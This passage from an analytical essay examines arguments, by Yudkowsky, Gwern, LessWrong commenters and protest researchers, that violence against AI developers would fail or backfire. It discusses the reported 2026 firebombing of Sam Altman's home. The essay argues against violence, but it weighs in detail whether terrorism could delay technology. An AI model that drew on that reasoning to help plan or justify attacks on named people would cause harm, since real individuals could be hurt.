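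He argues that individual violence can't replace such a treaty because a ban has to work everywhere. A superintelligence could kill people on the other side of the planet from the datacentre that produced it. No single executive, researcher or company is essential either. If the head of an AI laboratory tried to close it, the owners would appoint someone else, and if a government ruined one company, its competitors would buy the chips. Partial success would also achieve little. Preventing one coal power station leaves the world slightly cooler, but stopping 5 percent of AI research would slightly delay everyone's death rather than save 5 percent of people.

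Like Yudkowsky, Gwern thought in 2012 that states could control advanced computing through its hardware and that terrorists could not. He told a LessWrong reader that regulation with military-level enforcement "may well work". But Yudkowsky's argument doesn't depend on a theory of what terrorists want, so it would apply just as well to a disciplined group that cared only about preventing extinction.

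This argument, however, is about stopping AI directly. Someone might instead hope to frighten politicians into passing the ban, and companies' ability to replace their executives does not address that. On this point, Yudkowsky writes that nonviolent movements succeed more often, especially in states with functioning police, and that violent factions lose the sympathy of the public and of politicians. He names no studies, but Chenoweth and Stephan's figures broadly support his claim about success. Their violent campaigns include guerrilla wars, however, so the comparison is imperfect.

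The evidence on sympathy is less clear. One commenter, who had reviewed research on protests, cited a 2021 meta-analysis by Orazani and colleagues of experiments in which people read news articles about protests and rated the protesters' cause. Nonviolent protest raised support by a quarter of a standard deviation, while violent protest lowered it by 0.04 standard deviations, too little to distinguish from no effect. The experiments didn't test attacks such as firebombing a family home, which might repel people more than a violent demonstration does.

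Yudkowsky also answers a common taunt, that anyone who really expected extinction would already have turned to violence. He replies that being sure of a danger does not make a useless act work. A parent who is certain that their child has terminal cancer still can't cure it by killing puppies. People who feared nuclear war after 1945 built an international system to limit the spread of nuclear weapons. They did not attack uranium mine owners, because that would not have stopped other countries from getting the bomb. He adds that some accelerationists, who want AI to advance faster, have openly goaded their opponents towards violence, and that they wouldn't do so if they expected it to slow AI down. This is reasonable evidence of what those people expect, but they could be mistaken or enjoying the provocation.

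Another advocate of reducing AI risk, who had telephoned AI companies in 2025 to warn their security teams about Kirchner, also wrote an essay after the attack. The advocate argues mainly that violence would cause a backlash. It would help critics discredit the movement and give governments a reason to suppress dissent. It would also encourage governments to treat AI as a national security issue, which would make public oversight and international cooperation harder. The advocate cites Chenoweth and Stephan but concedes that the campaigns they studied sought independence or a change of regime, whereas the movement against AI wants a narrower change of policy. The advocate expects nonviolence to matter even more in that case but doesn't support this with evidence.

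The advocate's main example is environmentalism, which Gwern had also used. Gwern argued that violent environmentalists achieved almost nothing. The advocate thinks they did harm, because a small number of acts, mostly against property, put the word "ecoterrorist" into the language and made a peaceful movement look extreme. This is one reason the essay counts attacks on property as violence. Other reasons are that people will judge a movement by their own idea of violence, not the activists', and that attacks on property can escalate or injure people by accident. The example shows that a label can stick to a movement, but it doesn't show how much support or influence environmentalists lost.

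A LessWrong essay from 2025 had already listed about twenty ways in which attacks on AI developers could increase the risk of extinction. Many concern the people who would have to make AI safer. Laboratories could cite security as a reason to cancel outside audits and classify their research. Employees with doubts could come under suspicion, and cautious researchers might avoid the field altogether. Company leaders who feared for their lives might rush to finish their work. China's government, which tolerates no violence by private groups, could refuse to deal with anyone connected to the movement. These effects are plausible, but the author gives no data or historical cases to show how large they would be. In the comments, the author admitted leaving out the strongest case for violence for fear it would be quoted out of context.

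The essay's most useful argument is for people who think they have nothing left to lose. Even someone who puts the chance of extinction at 98 percent can make matters worse, because an increase to 99 percent would halve the chance of survival.

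## Objections to the argument and the replies

### The charge of inconsistency

One LessWrong commenter made a more careful version of the taunt that anyone who really expected extinction would already have turned to violence. The argument used expected value, which is the sum of each possible result's value multiplied by its probability. The commenter argued that people act on uncertain estimates all the time, so doubt is no excuse for holding back. The commenter did not call for violence, but thought that people with such beliefs were inconsistent if they refused even to discuss it.

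Expected value doesn't support the charge, because the size of a disaster says nothing about whether an attack makes it more or less likely. Suppose someone gives humanity a 5 percent chance of survival, all of it through lawful action such as research, regulation and treaties. He assumes, generously, that an attack has a 0.1 percent chance of saving everyone by itself. But it would also discredit the lawful efforts and cut their chance of success by a tenth, to 4.5 percent. The attack would then lower the total chance of survival to about 4.6 percent. Let *s* be the chance of survival through lawful action, *d* the share of that chance that an attack destroys, and *g* the chance that the attack adds. It improves the odds only if:

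*g* > *d* × *s*

The value of human survival multiplies both sides, so it cancels out. Someone who cares a thousand times more about extinction has a thousand times more reason to avoid an act that makes it more likely. The numbers in the example are invented, and nobody has measured *g* or *d* for AI. But the critic and the believer disagree about those two quantities, not about anyone's sincerity.

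The calculation is less useful for dissuading someone who thinks lawful action is hopeless, since he sees no chance of lawful success for an attack to reduce. A commenter on the Substack essay *Terrorism is bad actually* imagined someone who expects dangerous AI soon, has no faith in international cooperation, and hopes only to buy his family another month or two of normal life. The commenter saw honour in refusing violence even then, but thought the refusal needed reasons beyond the usual ones about AI risk.

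Even if *s* is close to zero, *g* has to be above zero, and there is little reason to think it is when companies can replace any executive. Despair about lawful action is also an unreliable guide to whether it can work. Yudkowsky recalls that some people in the 1940s and 1950s thought only a world dictatorship could stop every country from getting nuclear weapons, yet states greatly slowed their spread without one. He also says he told the backers of a proposed American ban on new datacentres that an AI could do the same harm from abroad. They later added limits on chip exports. These examples don't make a treaty likely, but they do count against treating its chance as zero.

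*Terrorism is bad actually* adds a reply that doesn't depend on estimates. Everyone thinks their own cause is the most important, and some of them are right. If high stakes were enough to justify violence, they would justify it for every group whose beliefs were frightening enough, and everyone would lose the protection of settling disputes by argument and law.

### The moral objection

Murder is wrong even when it works, and a person whose only reason not to kill is that killing would be ineffective might change his mind after one clever argument. For this reason, several LessWrong commenters were uneasy about long essays on why terrorism fails, when the writers could simply have called it evil. A reader of *Terrorism is bad actually* thought the moral reason was the only real one, since people in AI safety refrain from violence because they dislike it, not because they have studied its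 record. Others answered that attacking Altman was plainly evil, but that saying so would not persuade anyone already considering it.

When people asked Yudkowsky whether terrorism would be worth it if it could stop AI, he denied having said so and linked to his 2008 essay *Ends Don't Justify Means (Among Humans)*. In it he argues that people run on "corrupted hardware". They evolved to believe sincerely that they are seizing power for the good of the tribe, and then to use it for themselves. The feeling that a ruthless act would help everyone is therefore poor evidence that it would.

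His remedy is a rule against murdering for the good of the tribe, even when murder would be good for the tribe. He deliberately leaves out the word "seems", because if the rule forbade only murder that *seems* beneficial, people would reply that in their case the benefit was real.

The unilateralist's curse is little help when everyone in a movement makes the same mistake. If the bias comes from human nature, a person's friends will share it, so their agreement doesn't show that the person is right. A fixed rule against violence fills this gap because it protects them even when they all agree.

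This reply doesn't fully satisfy the objector. Yudkowsky says he supports such prohibitions on consequentialist grounds, because of the results of adopting them as habits of thought, and not because they are right in themselves. In his view, a well-designed AI without the human bias could be right to kill one person to save five. Someone who thinks murder wrongs the victim whatever the killer's mental flaws will find this explanation too indirect, even though it forbids the same acts.

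Moral and practical reasons are also harder to separate than the objection assumes. In *Moral Logics of Support for Nonviolent Resistance*, Dahlum and colleagues surveyed more than 5,000 people in 33 countries in autumn 2019 and varied the tactics of the movements they described. Respondents supported movements much more when the tactics were nonviolent rather than violent, mainly because they thought nonviolence was morally better and not because they expected it to work. *Terrorism is bad actually* similarly argues that terrorism fails largely because people punish it to protect a social rule they value.

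If the practical argument against violence depends on public disapproval, it could weaken wherever the public stops disapproving. After the killing of an American health insurance executive in December 2024, 41 percent of voters aged 18 to 29 told an Emerson College poll that the killing was completely or somewhat acceptable. Opponents of violence should therefore not rely on public disgust alone, although approval in a poll is not the same as a policy victory.

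### Terrorists as unusually inept people

Gwern's writing on "true fanatics" gives the third objection its best support. If terrorists lack dedication and coordination, and ordinary ability is enough, then the failures of real groups are weak evidence about a group that was both committed and well organised. Concern about AI is common among engineers, and Gwern notes in the same appendix that small groups of programmers and engineers routinely transform sectors of technology without being especially fanatical. A defender of his argument can't easily claim both that terrorists fail because of who they are and that anyone else would fail too.

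Two of his four reasons from 2012 do depend on who the attackers are. A disciplined group would not suffer from the dysfunction he describes, and people who cared only about the cause would not need promises of reward. His point about security depends partly on the attackers' skill. But the industry could still rebuild elsewhere, and states could still hunt the group down, however capable it was.

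Gwern's appendix also supports a better reply than the one he gives. He writes that people have tremendous power to destroy but limited power to build, because builders have to cooperate, while destroyers don't get in each other's way. People who fear AI need to build something, namely a ban that rival governments will accept, inspect and maintain for decades. Destruction can't produce such a ban.

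Gwern's historical examples fit this reading. He calls two groups of fanatics highly effective for their size: the Jewish rebels known as the sicarii and Japan's suicide pilots in the Second World War. But the Romans crushed the Jewish revolt, and Japan surrendered. He also mentions, as a worrying exception to his theory, a financial firm that lost two thirds of its staff in the attacks of September 2001 but reopened two days later and survived.

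People with the skill and patience to run a serious campaign are rare among terrorists, perhaps because they usually have other ways to influence events and are better placed to see that violence won't produce the result they want. If so, terrorists are inept partly because terrorism is unlikely to work. This is conjecture, since nobody can observe the campaigns that capable people decided against.

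The argument still holds against the objection, but in a narrower form. Gwern has grounds for saying that capable attackers could not cause a lasting worldwide halt, though he has no good grounds for saying that they could do little harm, and he doesn't believe that they could do so little.

### Delay instead of concessions

Most of the statistics in Gwern's essays measure whether governments met a group's demands. Someone who wants to slow down a technology might not need any concession, since even a month of delay would help. Some historical evidence supports this objection. Research on the Swing Riots of 1830 found that English farm workers who broke threshing machines materially delayed the machines' spread in the affected counties. Animal rights extremists later intimidated several scientists into leaving their fields.

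These successes were local, but they still helped the people involved. A farm worker kept his winter work if the machines stayed out of his own county, whereas keeping AI out of one county would protect nobody. Yudkowsky also points out that stopping 5 percent of research would add less than 5 percent to the time remaining, since researchers work in parallel.

Radical environmentalism is the closest modern comparison. The FBI attributed at least 600 crimes and more than $43 million in damage to American radical environmentalists between 1996 and 2002, but the industries they opposed carried on. Organised local opposition, most of it peaceful, has held up much larger investments. Data Center Watch counted $98 billion worth of datacentre projects that opponents blocked or delayed between March and June 2025. The comparison undermines the idea that only violence causes delay, though it doesn't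 prove that peaceful opposition can stop AI, because the two sums measure different things and a developer who loses one site may find another.

People who expect superintelligence within a few years may value a short delay more than Gwern did in 2012. But extra time helps only if someone uses it to make AI safer or to negotiate. An attack that made governments more secretive, or made companies less willing to talk to their critics, could waste more time than it gained.

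Critics also ask why states should be allowed to do what individuals may not. In *Time* magazine in 2023, Yudkowsky wrote that governments should be willing to destroy a rogue datacentre by airstrike, and some opponents have treated this as a disguised call for private attacks. He answers that any country could avoid an airstrike by complying with the proposed treaty. A private attacker can't promise safety in return for compliance, because a company head who gave in would have no assurance that the next attacker wanted the same thing.

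One LessWrong commenter objected that the argument treats states as more lawful than they are. In the English Civil War, Parliament used force against a king who was breaking the rules, and modern governments often apply their laws capriciously. This is a serious objection to the claim that official force is always more legitimate. It is weaker against the claim that official force would be more effective, because even a fairly capricious alliance of great powers could restrict chips worldwide and a secret group could not. State enforcement is also dangerous, since the country that defied the treaty might have nuclear weapons. Yudkowsky doubts that North Korea, for example, would answer a conventional strike with a nuclear one, but he can't be sure.

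### The evidence on backlash

If violence doesn't reliably turn people against a cause, one of the main practical arguments against it becomes weaker. A LessWrong commenter complained that experiments asking people what they think of violent groups ignore intimidation, since a successful group frightens people out of criticising it. The commenter also complained that no academic wants to write, or approve, a paper showing that violent protest works.

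The second complaint goes too far, because Pape and Thomas both published findings that terrorism achieves some gains. It also fits badly with the main experimental result. If journals suppressed findings favourable to violence, the published studies should show a large loss of support. The news-article experiments that Orazani and colleagues pooled showed almost no loss, with a 95 percent confidence interval from a fall of 0.19 standard deviations to a rise of 0.12. In these experiments, violence mostly just failed to bring the gain in support that peaceful protest would have brought.

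What people tell a researcher after reading an article may differ from how they vote. In *Do Protests Work?*, Dickens (2025) therefore left out laboratory experiments and looked for natural ones, in which chance decides where a protest takes place. Most of these use rain, because protesters tend to stay home in bad weather. A researcher can then compare places that had unexpected rain on the day of a planned protest with places that stayed dry.

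Omar Wasow applied this method to the violent protests of April 1968, the month Martin Luther King was murdered. He estimated that they shifted white voters towards the Republicans by 1.5 to 7.9 percent in that year's presidential election, probably enough to decide it. Dickens rates this as medium-quality evidence. Wasow also found that nonviolent protests helped the Democrats, but Dickens rates that evidence as low quality because it relies on ordinary correlations.

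Rainfall studies can also mislead. In a study of the 2020 Black Lives Matter protests, rainfall in six of nine periods without the main protests also seemed to affect the election, so Dickens excluded the study from his combined estimate. He discloses that he gave money to PauseAI US, which organises protests, and would prefer to find that protests work. He spends little time on Wasow's result and says he would advise against violence whatever it had been.

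Wasow's study is the best evidence of backlash of these studies, but it concerns riots in many cities during a national crisis. A lone attack on an executive differs in scale and in who suffers, and voters can punish a party more easily than a loose movement that runs no candidates.

Research on "radical flanks", the more extreme groups within a movement, gives the objection its strongest support. In two online experiments published in 2022, Brent Simpson, Robb Willer and Matthew Feinberg described moderate and radical groups in the animal rights and climate movements to 2,772 participants. Participants supported the same moderate group more when the radical group used tactics such as property destruction or violence, because the moderates looked more reasonable by comparison.

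The effect depends on people seeing two separate groups. The researchers told participants which group was which, but the public may not make that distinction after a real attack. *Meet the man accused of throwing a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman* (Lozano and Oyekanmi, 2026) profiled the suspect under a headline that called him an AI "doomer", a label critics also apply to peaceful researchers. The experiments also measured sympathy for a moderate group, not whether the group got the policy it wanted. They are a good reason to stop describing backlash as certain, but they are not evidence that an attack would help bring about a ban on superintelligence.

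### The social explanation and the Altman suspect

Gwern's social explanation predicts that people drawn to violence will seek friends and status in a group. Daniel Moreno-Gama, the man accused of attacking Sam Altman's home, fits this poorly. He worked part-time at a pizzeria and attended community college, according to the Associated Press' *Man accused of attacking OpenAI CEO Sam Altman's home pleads not guilty* (2026). No organisation is known to have recruited him. A LessWrong commenter had heard that at least two activist groups, Stop AI and PauseAI, explicitly rejected his open interest in violence. If that second-hand report is right, he could have kept whatever company those groups offered by giving up the idea of violence.

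A defender of the theory could answer that rejection made the suspect want recognition more. He reportedly wrote that he had to lead by example to prove his sincerity, according to a passage of the criminal complaint quoted by another commenter. Someone who wants to prove his sincerity has an audience in mind. But if acceptance by a group and rejection by one both count as social motives, almost any attacker would confirm the theory. Gwern based it on organisations whose members already knew each other, and it was never a good account of people who act alone.

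Gwern's dismissal of madness as an explanation doesn't carry over either. He relied on interviews with the families of suicide bombers, and organisations had selected and prepared those bombers. Moreno-Gama's lawyers said in April that he had been having "an acute mental health crisis", according to Bloomberg Government's *Sam Altman Attacker Had Mental Health Crisis, Defense Says* (2026). They also called the case a property crime at best, but the judge considered him a danger to the public and kept him in custody.

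Terrorism researchers have also proposed an explanation based on grievance, arguing in a 2026 article that AI creates conditions that have often come before political violence. People lose work, benefits or safety through automated decisions and can't identify who is responsible, and the technology changes faster than courts and regulators can respond. Some may then blame visible individuals. Fear of extinction is a special case because the harm lies entirely in the future. On this account, the fear can lead to violence only when someone finds the threat credible and believes that lawful means of preventing it have failed.

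Grievance fits what prosecutors say about Moreno-Gama's writings better than a search for friends does. It also fits an attack four days earlier on the home of an Indianapolis councillor who had supported a datacentre. The attacker left a note opposing such projects. But hundreds of millions of people have some grievance about AI, and hardly any have attacked anyone. The article accepts this and calls grievance necessary but not sufficient. It develops its theory from historical comparisons and doesn't test it on a representative set of cases.

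Grievance may explain the choice of cause, while illness or a wish for recognition explains why one person acts and others who share the grievance do not. If Gwern is right, friends and a place in a peaceful group should do the most to prevent attacks. The grievance account implies that people also need evidence that lawful opposition can change something, and that governments would make violence more likely by treating all critics of AI as potential extremists.
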